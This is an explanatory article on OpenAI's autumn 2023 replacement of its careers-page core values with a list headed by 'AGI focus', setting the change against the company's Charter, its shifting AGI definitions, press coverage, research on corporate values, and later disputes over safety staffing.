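# OpenAI's 2023 rewrite of its core values around "AGI focus"

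## OpenAI's stated values before October 2023

In autumn 2023 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, replaced the six "core values" on its careers page with five new ones and put "AGI focus" at the top. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. OpenAI did not announce the change. *OpenAI has quietly changed its 'core values'* (Matsakis, 2023) reported it on the news site Semafor on 12 October, and commentators took it as a sign that the company's priorities had changed. Whether they were right depends partly on what OpenAI had told the public, its investors and its job applicants before then.

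Sam Altman, Elon Musk and four others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Musk left its board in February 2018. By 2019, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars, much of it for computing power, and that no existing legal structure would let them raise it while giving priority to the mission. In March 2019 they set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary, OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) explained that investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, which was 100 times their investment for first-round investors. Anything above the limit went to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary. OpenAI LP then had around 100 employees and described its business as developing new AI technologies, "not commercial products".

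That changed fairly quickly. Microsoft invested a billion dollars by the summer, OpenAI began selling businesses access to its GPT language models, and on 30 November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which drew 100 million users in two months, according to New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023). The capped-profit arrangement has since ended too. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a duty to advance a stated mission) in October 2025, with ordinary shares and the nonprofit still in control.

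### Mission statement, Charter and core values

OpenAI has set out its purposes in a mission statement, a 2018 document called the Charter, and the core values on its careers page. Press accounts sometimes confuse these. Matsakis, for instance, called the Charter a "mission statement". The three texts differ in audience and in how binding they are, and changing one does not change the others.

OpenAI has long described its mission on its website as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The mission statement in its annual US nonprofit tax return was longer and worded differently. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the filings. For 2016 and 2017, the goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and OpenAI added that it wanted to share its plans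 and capabilities openly. The sentence about sharing was gone by the 2020 filing. For 2021, OpenAI changed the goal to building "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and for 2022 it inserted the word "safely". It kept the 2022 wording, AI "that safely benefits humanity", for 2023, the year of the new core values. None of the filings for 2016 to 2023 uses the term "artificial general intelligence", although OpenAI used it on its website throughout the second half of that period.

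A charity's stated purpose can matter in court, but nobody has yet established how much OpenAI's does. Musk sued Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, for "breach of charitable trust", alleging that they had abandoned the founding mission and profited from doing so. Both denied the allegations. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public (2026) reported that this finding let the jury avoid deciding whether a breach had taken place.

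In the Charter, OpenAI turned the mission into commitments, addressed to the world at large and to rival laboratories in particular. OpenAI arranged them under four headings:

- **Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (a fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's interest). It will avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and will try to limit conflicts of interest among its staff and backers.
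- **Long-term safety.** OpenAI will do the research needed to make AGI safe and press other developers to adopt it.
- **Technical leadership.** OpenAI must itself be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy on policy and safety "alone would be insufficient".
- **Cooperative orientation.** OpenAI will work with other institutions and provide public goods, though it expects to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grow.

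The best-known passage in OpenAI's Charter is under long-term safety. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The terms are loose. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and named no one other than itself to decide whether a rival was value-aligned or how close it was to AGI. The promise was still on OpenAI's website when the Internet Archive copied the Charter page on 12 January 2023, at which time the earlier core values were also posted. In February 2023, Altman cited it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the arrangements meant to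 keep the company's incentives aligned with its mission, along with the cap on returns and the nonprofit's power to override commercial interests.

On paper, the Charter bound people inside the company. When OpenAI created the subsidiary, it gave the subsidiary a "primary fiduciary obligation" to advance the Charter's aims, and had every investor and employee sign an agreement accepting that this obligation came ahead of their own financial stake. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the company's later restructuring, quotes the operating agreement as saying that the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI apparently also linked employees' pay to how well they adhered to the Charter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) attributes this to a report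 by Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review. It is much less clear who outside the company could have enforced any of this.

The core values have no comparable standing. They are a short list on a recruitment page, addressed to potential applicants and, by extension, current staff, and they describe the sort of colleague OpenAI wants. On that page, OpenAI attached no duty to the values and made no promise to outsiders about them. It could rewrite them without asking a board, a regulator or an investor, and when it changed them in 2023, it left the Charter as it was. The list is therefore weak evidence of the company's obligations, though it may be better evidence of what managers wanted to hear from new recruits.

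### What OpenAI meant by AGI

OpenAI had at least three definitions of AGI in circulation by autumn 2023, which matters for a value called "AGI focus".

The oldest of these three definitions of AGI is in OpenAI's Charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, a system would have to do better than people at most paid work, largely without supervision. Altman's February 2023 post referred to AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy and gives no way to measure the result. In September 2023, New York Magazine quoted him as setting the standard at "a median human that you could hire as a co-worker".

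Altman defined AGI both as "generally smarter than humans" and as the equivalent of a "median human" co-worker, and he seems to have used whichever definition suited the occasion. Al-Sibai, in *The Ever-So-Ethical OpenAI Just Replaced Its “Core Values” With Completely Different Ones*, an article for the technology site Futurism, argued that he had "downgraded" AGI between February and September 2023, from something superhuman to something about as clever as the average person. The definitions do differ, but the "median human" one came first. Altman had already given it in a conversation with the investor Reid Hoffman, which Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* summarises and which Greylock's *OpenAI's Sam Altman AI for the Next Era* dates to August 2022. By January 2023, Altman had defined AGI this way several times, according to the writer Daniel Miessler (Miessler (2023), in *OpenAI’s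 Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*).

The co-worker definition is also more demanding than the phrase suggests. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire* reproduces a longer version of the quotation, in which the system could do anything a remote colleague could do from behind a computer, including learning to be a doctor or "a very competent coder". (The article places the remark on a different podcast, but the wording closely matches the Hoffman conversation.) Miessler objected that a person of median IQ would struggle to become a solid programmer, attorney or scientist, and said such work really requires an IQ of about 120. He added that a company with one such system could "hire" a thousand of them, none of which would get tired.

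In another respect, Altman's definition is less demanding than the Charter's. It covers only work that someone can do at a computer, a limit the Charter doesn't have, and it requires the system to match an ordinary colleague rather than outperform people, as the Charter requires. A system could easily meet Altman's definition some years before it met the Charter's. An employee who used AGI to judge what was worth working on would have had to guess which definition the company meant.

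### The six values and their wording

The Internet Archive's dated copies of OpenAI's careers page show two slightly different versions of the earlier list. The table gives the version on the page on 31 October 2022, with the edits OpenAI had made by 18 March 2023.

| Value, October 2022 | How OpenAI explained it | Wording in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Audacious | We make "big bets" and are "unafraid to go against established norms" | "bold bets"; "aren't afraid" |
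| Thoughtful | We "thoroughly consider the consequences of our work" and welcome "heterogeneity of thought" | "diversity of thought" |
| Unpretentious | The "boring work" does not deter us, and we are "not motivated to prove we have the best ideas" | "not deterred" in place of "undeterred" |
| Pragmatic & Impact-Driven | We are "builders who care deeply about real-world implications and applications" | Name cut to "Impact-driven"; same sentence |
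| Collaborative | "Many of our biggest advances" grow out of work "across multiple teams" | "Our biggest advances", without "Many of" |
| Growth-oriented | We believe in "the power of feedback" and encourage "continuous learning and growth" | No change |

The 14 January 2023 capture of OpenAI's *Join us in shaping the future of technology* page has the October wording for all six values, so the edits date from the following two months. Most of them tidy the prose. Swapping "heterogeneity" for "diversity" makes no difference that an applicant would notice, and the only value to lose part of its name, "Pragmatic & Impact-Driven", kept its explanation intact. OpenAI was also revising the rest of the page, where it rewrote the list of staff benefits and cut a long statement on diversity and inclusion to one sentence. The company was evidently willing to edit its values when it revised its website,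 but in those two months it kept all six in the same order.

It is unclear when OpenAI first posted the list, but it was online by 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT and the rapid hiring that followed.

None of the six values mentions AGI or safety. "Thoughtful" comes closest, since it refers to the consequences of the work, and "Impact-driven" mentions "real-world implications". The rest of the list could describe a company in many other industries. A reader who compares only the two lists will conclude that AGI first appeared on the careers page in autumn 2023 and that safety had never appeared there.

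The text around the list initially mentioned AGI. In October 2022, the page opened with OpenAI's mission "to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) which benefits all of humanity", directly above the core values. This wording was narrower than the Charter, under which OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI. By 14 January 2023, OpenAI had replaced that opening with a call for people to help it create "safe and beneficial AI". The closest remaining reference to AGI was "general-purpose artificial intelligence", in the diversity statement near the bottom. By 18 March, in OpenAI's revised *Join us in shaping the future of technology*, that phrase had also become "AI", though the opening sentence still included "safe and beneficial".

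Over one winter, OpenAI dropped AGI from its pitch to applicants but kept safety. The company was still pursuing AGI in those months, when Miessler quoted Altman as saying "We're very much here to build AGI" and Altman published a long post on how OpenAI planned to get there. A likelier explanation than lost interest is that somebody rewrote the page for a wider pool of applicants, many of whom would have known OpenAI only from ChatGPT, but OpenAI has given no reason for the edit. The six earlier values were still up on 25 September 2023, the date of the last capture that Matsakis cites. The new list that autumn returned AGI to the careers page, where it had been at the top a year before.

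## What changed on the careers page in autumn 2023

Matsakis published her Semafor report on 12 October 2023. She had compared OpenAI's live careers page with the Internet Archive's copy of 25 September and found that the list of values had changed. Her short report gave the headings of both lists, quoted one sentence from the new list ("Anything that doesn't help with that is out of scope") and concluded that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on developing AGI. She left out the rest of the explanatory text, which shows more about the change than the headings do. OpenAI did not immediately reply to her request for comment.

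The British newspaper The Independent also asked OpenAI whether the new values meant a new direction for the company (*ChatGPT creator quietly changes core values from ‘thoughtful’ to ‘scrappy’*, 2023), and Al-Sibai asked about its conflicting definitions of AGI, but neither reported an answer. According to the news site TechRound, OpenAI had not publicly clarified its reasons for the change.

Within a week of the Semafor report, Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, appeared at the WSJ Tech Live conference in California. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023), a Fortune article that reported their appearance, is about Altman's view of AI and creativity. It is unclear whether anyone at the conference raised the values, and no later explanation from OpenAI has come to light.

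### When it happened, and who noticed

OpenAI changed the list between 25 September, when the earlier version was still on the page, and 12 October, when Matsakis read the new one there. The Independent gives a wider window, from 25 September to 16 October, based on the Internet Archive's captures. Its end date is too late, because the new list had already appeared in at least two articles besides Semafor's. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI has quietly modified its core values* (2023) came out on 15 October. Al-Sibai's article was out by then too, because GPT Newsroom's rewritten version of it, *OpenAI Replaces “Core Values” with New Ethical Guidelines* (2023), has the same date.

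Some of the coverage gives other dates for the archived page. Al-Sibai credits Semafor but dates the capture to 21 September. She may have opened a different copy or made a mistake, but the window for the change is the same either way, because the earlier list was still up on 25 September. Wallstreetcn gives the right day but the wrong year, 2022. CryptoRank's *OpenAI Shifts Core Values, Emphasizing AGI Focus and Intensity*, a repost of an article from the site Cryptopolitan, describes the 25 September capture as evidence of the new values, but it shows the old ones. The same article traces the earlier list back to at least January 2022, again citing the Internet Archive. If that is right, the list lasted at least 20 months, but the article is wrong about the September capture and may be wrong about this one too.

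Semafor published the earliest report with a known date, on the afternoon of 12 October. The Independent credits Business Insider with spotting the change first, which is hard to reconcile with the dates, since Business Insider would have to have published before Semafor. Al-Sibai, writing by 15 October, credits Semafor. The Independent's article cites a capture from 16 October, so it appeared at least four days after Semafor's. Its reporter probably found the story through Business Insider and took it for the original.

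### The five new values

A stored copy of the careers page has the full list. OpenAI explained the five values like this:

- **AGI focus.** OpenAI's aim is "safe, beneficial AGI" with a "massive positive impact" on the future of humanity. Work that does not contribute to this aim is "out of scope".
- **Intense and scrappy.** Building something exceptional takes urgency and hard work, "often on unglamorous stuff", and everything the company chooses to do is important. Staff should "be unpretentious and do what works", and should look for the best ideas wherever they come from.
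- **Scale.** Scale "is magic", whether in OpenAI's models, its systems, its processes, its ambitions or "ourselves". "When in doubt, scale it up."
- **Make something people love.** OpenAI's technology and products should have a "transformatively positive effect" on people's lives.
- **Team spirit.** The company's biggest advances, "and differentiation", come from effective collaboration within and between teams. Those teams have "increasingly different identities and priorities", but their overall purpose and goals must stay "perfectly aligned". "Nothing is someone else's problem."

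The stored copy is undated, but its wording matches what The Independent and the business site Business2Community quoted when the list was new. Slashpage's *“AGI focus” that can be done with OpenAI*, a translated commentary, also gives all five values with much the same explanations.

OpenAI's list of core values went from six to five, while the explanations grew from about 80 words to about 135. All six earlier headings were adjectives that could describe a colleague. In the 2023 list, only "Intense and scrappy" is like this ("scrappy" here means resourceful and determined, as a small company has to be). The other four headings name a goal, a method, an instruction and an attitude. The earlier explanations described what "we" are like or believe, and the new ones mixed such descriptions with direct orders to "do what works" and "scale it up".

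OpenAI did not change the staff benefits listed below the values. The list in the stored copy is identical to the one posted in March 2023.

### The two lists compared

The table compares each earlier value, in its March 2023 wording, with the closest match in the new list. The March wording probably lasted until the change, since Business2Community quotes "bold bets" and "boring work" in its comparison with the 25 September capture.

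| Earlier value | Closest match in the 2023 list | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Audacious: "bold bets", going against "established norms" | "Our ambitions", under Scale | Mostly dropped |
| Thoughtful: considering consequences, welcoming "diversity of thought" | No direct match | Dropped |
| Unpretentious: doing the "boring work", no need to prove "we have the best ideas" | "Unglamorous stuff", "be unpretentious" and finding the best ideas anywhere, under Intense and scrappy | Kept in new words |
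| Impact-driven: care about "real-world implications and applications" | Positive effects on humanity (AGI focus) and on people's lives (Make something people love) | Partly kept |
| Collaborative: "our biggest advances" come from work across teams | The same claim, under Team spirit | Kept and extended |
| Growth-oriented: feedback, "continuous learning and growth" | No direct match | Dropped |

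Matsakis wrote that OpenAI had revised "all" of its core values. OpenAI did replace every heading, but it kept some of the content. The explanation of "Team spirit" begins with the same three words as the explanation of "Collaborative" and makes the same point, so whoever wrote the new list apparently had the old one in front of them. "Unpretentious" is no longer a heading, but the new list still contains the word and both of the ideas OpenAI had used to explain it, that somebody has to do the dull work and that it doesn't matter who has the best idea.

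Press comparisons that relied on the headings got some of the changes wrong. The Independent listed "collaborative" among the words that "intense and scrappy" had replaced, and TechRound wrote that OpenAI was moving away from collaboration. CryptoRank traced "Intense and scrappy" to "audacious" and "thoughtful", though most of what it kept from the old values came from "unpretentious". Business2Community compared the explanations and noticed that "unpretentious" had survived, but it also paired the similar-sounding headings "Growth-oriented" and "Scale". OpenAI had explained "Growth-oriented" as learning from feedback, while "Scale" is about size. Their only link is the word "ourselves" in the list of things to scale, which may just refer to hiring.

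"Impact-driven" is a less clear case. OpenAI still wanted its work to matter outside the company, and arguably put this more strongly, using the words "massive" and "transformatively". But the new list mentions only positive effects. The "implications" of a technology can also be bad, and an employee who cares about them might conclude that a product should wait.

### What OpenAI dropped

The clearest loss is "Thoughtful". OpenAI no longer told applicants that its staff "thoroughly consider the consequences" of their work, and the new list has no similar value. OpenAI also dropped diversity of thought. The new instruction to find the best ideas wherever they come from overlaps with it a little, but an employee can do that without wanting colleagues who think differently. Feedback and continuous learning disappeared altogether, as did the willingness to go against established norms, which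 none of the headlines mentioned.

A careers page has room for only a few values, so dropping these qualities from the list doesn't mean OpenAI had stopped wanting them. The unchanged benefits section offered an annual stipend for learning and development. In its undated *Interview guide*, OpenAI says it looks for people with "diverse perspectives and backgrounds".

### What OpenAI added

"AGI focus" is the only value in either list that rules out any work. The earlier list described qualities for employees to aim for but gave them no grounds for rejecting a project. Under the new list, anyone proposing a project would have to explain how it helped to build safe, beneficial AGI. The strictness of this test would depend on who applied it. A product that earned money for research or attracted good engineers could be said to help, and OpenAI had more than one definition of AGI. The careers page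 gave no examples of work that was out of scope.

OpenAI did not say that it had listed the values in order of importance, although GPT Newsroom called AGI focus the "top priority" and The Independent called it the "top value". The rule about scope partly supports these descriptions because, read literally, it applies to everything the other four values encourage. A product that people loved but that did nothing for AGI would still be out of scope.

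In AI research, scaling usually means training larger models on more data with more computing power, which is largely how OpenAI had developed its GPT models. With the value "Scale", the company extended this idea to its processes, ambitions and people, and made scaling up the default when in doubt. The earlier list had no such default, though "Thoughtful" gave employees who were unsure about a project a reason to consider what it might lead to. Business2Community called the new advice risky in a field that demands precision and "ethical consideration". That criticism is fair if the advice applies to every decision, but OpenAI may have been thinking mainly of engineering decisions, such as whether to try a method on a larger model.

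Urgency was new as well. None of the earlier explanations mentioned speed or hard work, unless a tolerance for boring tasks counts.

The earlier list did not mention products either, only "builders" and "applications". OpenAI had disclaimed commercial products in 2019, so "Make something people love" reflects how much the company had changed by the time it had ChatGPT to sell. Business2Community saw this value as a shift from an objective measure of impact to a subjective one, the affection of users. That reading fits the heading better than the explanation, where OpenAI asks for a positive effect on people's lives. People sometimes love products that do them little good, and OpenAI did not say whether affection or benefit should take priority.

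Under "Team spirit", OpenAI added the word "differentiation", a business term for what sets a company apart from its competitors, to the existing sentence about collaboration. In the next sentence, which had no equivalent in the earlier list, OpenAI acknowledged that its teams were growing apart in identity and priorities but insisted that their goals stay "perfectly aligned". This is an unusual thing to tell job applicants, and it suggests that managers already saw the differences between teams as a problem.

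### The word "safe"

OpenAI also added the word "safe" to its values, a change that most of the coverage passed over. The word is in the first sentence of the first value in the 2023 list. None of the six earlier values contained it, and OpenAI had used it on the careers page only in the text above them.

This affects the meaning of the rule about scope. On the page, "that" refers to building AGI that is safe and beneficial. Matsakis quoted the rule without the sentence before it, so a reader of her report would naturally take "that" to mean the development of AGI. Research that made AGI safer without bringing it closer would be in scope under the full wording but doubtful under the shortened one. Slashpage departs further from the original wording, paraphrasing the rule as excluding anything "that does not help AGI". Al-Sibai and The Independent quoted both sentences in full, but neither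 remarked that "safe" was new to the values. Business2Community came closest, treating the commitment to safe AGI as a trace of the old thoughtfulness.

Adding "safe" does not make up for the loss of "Thoughtful". "Thoughtful" described how employees worked, whereas "safe" describes the system they hope to build, and OpenAI did not explain what employees should do differently to build it. The word may not even reflect a decision about safety. OpenAI had called for "safe and beneficial" AI in the page's introduction earlier that year, and whoever wrote the new list could easily have taken both adjectives from there.

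## How the change was read, and the evidence for each reading

Commentators read the new list as a sign that OpenAI cared about little except AGI, as a choice of speed over caution, or as proof that its "core" values had never meant much. Al-Sibai called the list "corporate blather" and asked whether values that a company could replace "at the drop of a hat" had ever been core. In the same article, she also thought the list showed the company's "single-minded focus" on AGI. Wallstreetcn hinted at this too when it asked whether OpenAI was going "all out" to develop AGI.

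The idea that OpenAI was giving up caution for speed comes mainly from The Independent's headline, "from 'thoughtful' to 'scrappy'". The article itself doesn't argue this, and notes that OpenAI had "consistently called for a careful approach" to AGI. Business2Community did argue it, finding "a sense of urgency at all costs" in the combination of "Intense and scrappy" with "when in doubt, scale it up", and suggesting that OpenAI might be hurrying to build AGI before anyone else. But it concluded, much more mildly, that OpenAI was trying to balance speed and safety.

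These were all journalists' judgements, based on the wording of a web page. Matsakis, Al-Sibai, The Independent and Business2Community did not quote any AI researchers or current or former employees about the list. The Independent quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but on the dangers of superhuman AI in general.

Al-Sibai's two arguments are hard to reconcile. If the values were empty, they could hardly show what OpenAI was going to do. She could be right about both only if the list fairly reflected what the company's managers wanted people to hear but was a poor guide to its conduct.

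### The case for continuity

It is also possible that OpenAI's priorities had not changed. This is an inference, but a fair amount of evidence supports it. AGI was already the mission, and Matsakis noted in her original report that OpenAI had said for years that it wanted to build it. The journalist Karen Hao has reported on a 2020 memo in which Altman praised being small, focused and "intense", three years before "Intense and scrappy" appeared on the careers page.

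Wired described much the same culture just before the change, in a feature that was in circulation by 18 September, when the earlier list of values was still up. In *What OpenAI Really Wants*, Levy (2023) called OpenAI's staff "fanatical" in their pursuit of safe AGI. He added that building AGI seemed to excite the researchers more than making it safe did. When he asked several executives whether someone who did not believe AGI was coming could be comfortable at the company, most doubted it.

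OpenAI's managers may have put AGI at the top of the list as a filter, to attract applicants who shared the older staff's aims and put off those who just wanted a job at a famous company. Hao reports that the staff grew from about 300 to 600, and that there was a complaint in mid-2023 about new hires who did not care about AGI. *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) reports that hundreds of people joined after the release of ChatGPT, many of them from product, sales and marketing jobs. Earlier employees had mostly come from AI research or safety.

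A filter would explain "AGI focus" and "Intense and scrappy" quite well. It might also explain why OpenAI told applicants, under "Team spirit", that its teams had "increasingly different identities and priorities". It explains "Make something people love" less well, since that value would likely appeal to the product people the older staff were worried about. And it doesn't explain why OpenAI dropped "Thoughtful", because a company can keep the same mission while becoming less careful about how it pursues it.

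The continuity argument and Al-Sibai's "single-minded focus" reading both put AGI at the centre of the company, but they differ over whether anything changed in autumn 2023. A product or research programme that OpenAI had cancelled as "out of scope" would be good evidence of a change, but none of the commentators named one.

OpenAI seems to have used the list for more than recruiting. Its undated office design guidelines repeat the 2023 values, with slightly different wording in places, as principles that "also shape the design and experience" of the workplace. Using the values in office design is quite different from using them to decide which projects to fund.

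### Whether published values predict conduct

Researchers have tested Al-Sibai's suspicion on other companies. For *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2013), Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales collected the values listed on the websites of all the large US firms in the S&P 500 between June and October 2011. About 85% of the firms had a section on their culture. The researchers sorted the 50 most common values into nine groups and found that 80% of firms advertised innovation and 70% advertised integrity. They then checked whether firms that advertised certain values had higher profit as a share of sales, a higher Tobin's q (market value relative to the cost of replacing the firm's assets), more satisfied customers and fewer class-action lawsuits.

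Guiso and colleagues found no relationship between advertised values and profit, Tobin's q or lawsuits. Customers were more satisfied with firms that advertised integrity, perhaps because firms partly aim such statements at them. The researchers also suggested that many of the values were "cheap talk", since a company can easily claim integrity on its website. In the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2015, they concluded that "proclaimed values appear irrelevant".

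Employees' views of their managers were more informative. Guiso and colleagues used survey answers from about 410,000 full-time employees at 679 companies, who rated how far they agreed that management was honest and that its "actions match its words". Among the publicly traded firms, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived integrity was associated with a rise of 0.19 standard deviations in Tobin's q and 0.09 in profitability. The researchers cautioned that these correlations do not prove that integrity causes success.

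Profits and share prices are only a rough guide to whether a company lives by its values. Donald Sull and two colleagues tested this more directly in *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2020. They compared the official values of 444 large organisations with employees' reviews of them on Glassdoor. The whole analysis drew on more than 1.2 million reviews. For each of nine common values, they scored a company by the share of relevant reviews that were positive, and they gave an official value more weight if the company listed fewer values. They then compared how companies ranked on the two measures within each industry.

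The researchers reported "no correlation" between the values a company emphasised and how well employees thought it lived up to them. For four of the nine values (collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity), the relationship was slightly negative. "No correlation" is a little too strong, since according to a footnote the results for agility, innovation and respect were statistically significant, though very weak. Agility, which in this study included speed and entrepreneurship, is the closest of the nine to "Intense and scrappy". If OpenAI was at all like these companies, its new emphasis on urgency was slightly more likely than its promise of collaboration to match its employees' experience.

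OpenAI was much younger than most of these companies, and neither study followed a company after it rewrote its values. The studies give good reason to doubt that the earlier list had made OpenAI thoughtful or that the 2023 list would make it focused, but they do not show that the lists were uninformative. MIT Sloan Management Review argues that official values show what leaders consider critical for success, and recommends values that are specific to the company and tell people how to behave. The 2023 list was an improvement by that standard, since few other companies could have put "AGI focus" on a careers page.

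Guiso and colleagues also give some theoretical support to the idea of a filter. They argue that a firm can advertise a value to attract and keep people who share it. They could not test this with their data.

### Altman's dismissal and return

In November 2023, about five weeks after Matsakis's report, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" and removed Brockman as its chairman. Hundreds of employees threatened to resign, and Altman returned as chief executive within days. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it, but later wrote that he "deeply regretted" taking part. He and several other directors left the board.

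No available source connects the list with the dismissal or the departures that followed. These events can only help show which reading best describes the company.

At the time, many observers thought the board had dismissed Altman because of a conflict between commercial speed and safety. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) thought that an *Atlantic* article by Hao and Charlie Warzel "strongly supports" this explanation. If they were right, the board was worried about the same trade of caution for speed that The Independent's headline implied. But the board's stated reason was about honesty, and later evidence suggests it meant what it said. For example, Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes internal memos alleging "deceptions and manipulations" by Altman. Both concerns may have played a part. The dismissal is therefore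 weak evidence about OpenAI's priorities, though Altman's return left safety-minded directors with less power.

### Computing power for safety research

OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team is a better test. The company set up the team in July 2023, three months before the new list became public, to find ways to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher, led it. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

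*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six anonymous sources who said that the team's quarterly budgets never came close to the promised 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra processors between budgets. Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The team did publish one notable paper in December 2023, on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

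The promise was vague about timing. One source said the team never learned whether the 20% would come in equal yearly parts or mostly in the fourth year. If mostly in the fourth, a small allocation in the first year would not have broken the promise. But OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year period, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. U.S. senators later wrote to ask whether the company still planned to honour the commitment, which they described as one to AI safety research in general. Much later, daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a brief summary of the New Yorker investigation, put the team's actual share at 1–2%.

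Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the November boardroom fight over Altman, when Sutskever stopped working at the company and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the problems had been there from the start. If that is right, OpenAI was already denying the team its share while "Thoughtful" was on the company's careers page. The change of values plays no role in either account.

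Still, research on controlling superhuman AI clearly fell under "AGI focus", but managers turned down the team's requests. This supports Al-Sibai's doubts about how much the values mattered. The best defence of the company is that its leaders wanted safety but preferred a different way of achieving it, as their answer to Leike suggests.

### Leike's criticism and OpenAI's reply

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever announced his own departure. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He did not say when the disagreement began.

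Leike wanted OpenAI to become a "safety-first AGI company", according to an Associated Press report in the Milwaukee Independent, and thought it overdue in "getting incredibly serious" about what AGI would mean. He told the colleagues he was leaving to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with appropriate gravitas. He might well have welcomed a value called "AGI focus" if the company had followed it the way he had in mind.

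Altman replied that Leike was right and that "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it". He and Brockman then posted a longer answer. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported that they conceded that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy". They promised rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities", which Kahn took to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. Altman and Brockman also said that OpenAI did not yet know when it would reach its "safety bar for releases", and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. Accepting delays is the opposite of urgency at all costs, but this was a statement of intent made under public criticism.

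### Who left, and what they objected to

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, said that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there, roughly 16 were left by August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up" as the company moved towards products and commerce. His own concerns had begun before November 2023, but he said that the removal of three safety-focused directors "sealed the deal".

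In the reply Goldman printed, OpenAI did not dispute the numbers. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial.

The count is one former employee's estimate, and he could not speak for everyone who had left. It covers only people working on the long-term risks of AGI. In May 2024, many dozens of OpenAI employees were still working on AI safety more broadly, according to Goldman, and some members of the Superalignment team moved to similar projects elsewhere in the company. There is also disagreement about how much the loss mattered. The AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered fears of AI threatening humanity overblown, so a smaller AGI safety staff would presumably have troubled them less.

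Both Leike and Kokotajlo complained mainly that products were crowding out safety work. Two watchdog groups made the same charge a year later, in The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises* (2025). Putting products ahead of safety is a different fault from caring too much about AGI, and in some ways the opposite. A company focused single-mindedly on AGI would treat products as a distraction, or at most as a way to pay for research. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Willison quotes, welcomed AI companies' "shift away from scaling and AGI dreams" towards behaving like ordinary product companies. He was writing about the whole industry, but the shift he described was away from two of OpenAI's five values, "AGI focus" and "Scale".

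The events of 2023 and 2024 therefore fit the charge of trading caution for speed better than they fit Al-Sibai's "single-minded focus", if "speed" includes the speed of releasing products. The two readings overlap, though, because Kokotajlo also worried about AGI itself. He believed OpenAI was "fairly close" to building it and unready for the consequences, and he told Goldman that companies racing to AGI have every incentive to conclude that humanity would be better off if they won. If he is right, selling products and hurrying towards AGI were not really rival priorities at OpenAI, and safety research could lose out to both.

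## How OpenAI's stated values changed again by 2026

By March 2026, OpenAI had also replaced the 2023 list. Its main careers page had four new values and, below them, four "operating principles". Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Careers Page* holds a copy of the page from 20 March. OpenAI told applicants that the values "guide our decision-making" and the principles "define how we work together".

| Later list | How OpenAI explained it | Closest match in the 2023 list |
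|---|---|---|
| Humanity first (value) | Staff are "passionate about benefitting people and society" | Positive impact on humanity, under AGI focus |
| Act with humility (value) | Recognise "the limits of our own knowledge" and "the possibility of being wrong" | "Be unpretentious", loosely |
| Feel the AGI (value) | AGI has "potential for upside and downside", and building it takes "a deep sense of responsibility" | AGI focus |
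| Ship joy (value) | Develop products that "can transform how people live their lives" | Make something people love |
| Find a way (principle) | Teams choose "an approach that works", and ideas "come from anywhere" | "Do what works", under Intense and scrappy |
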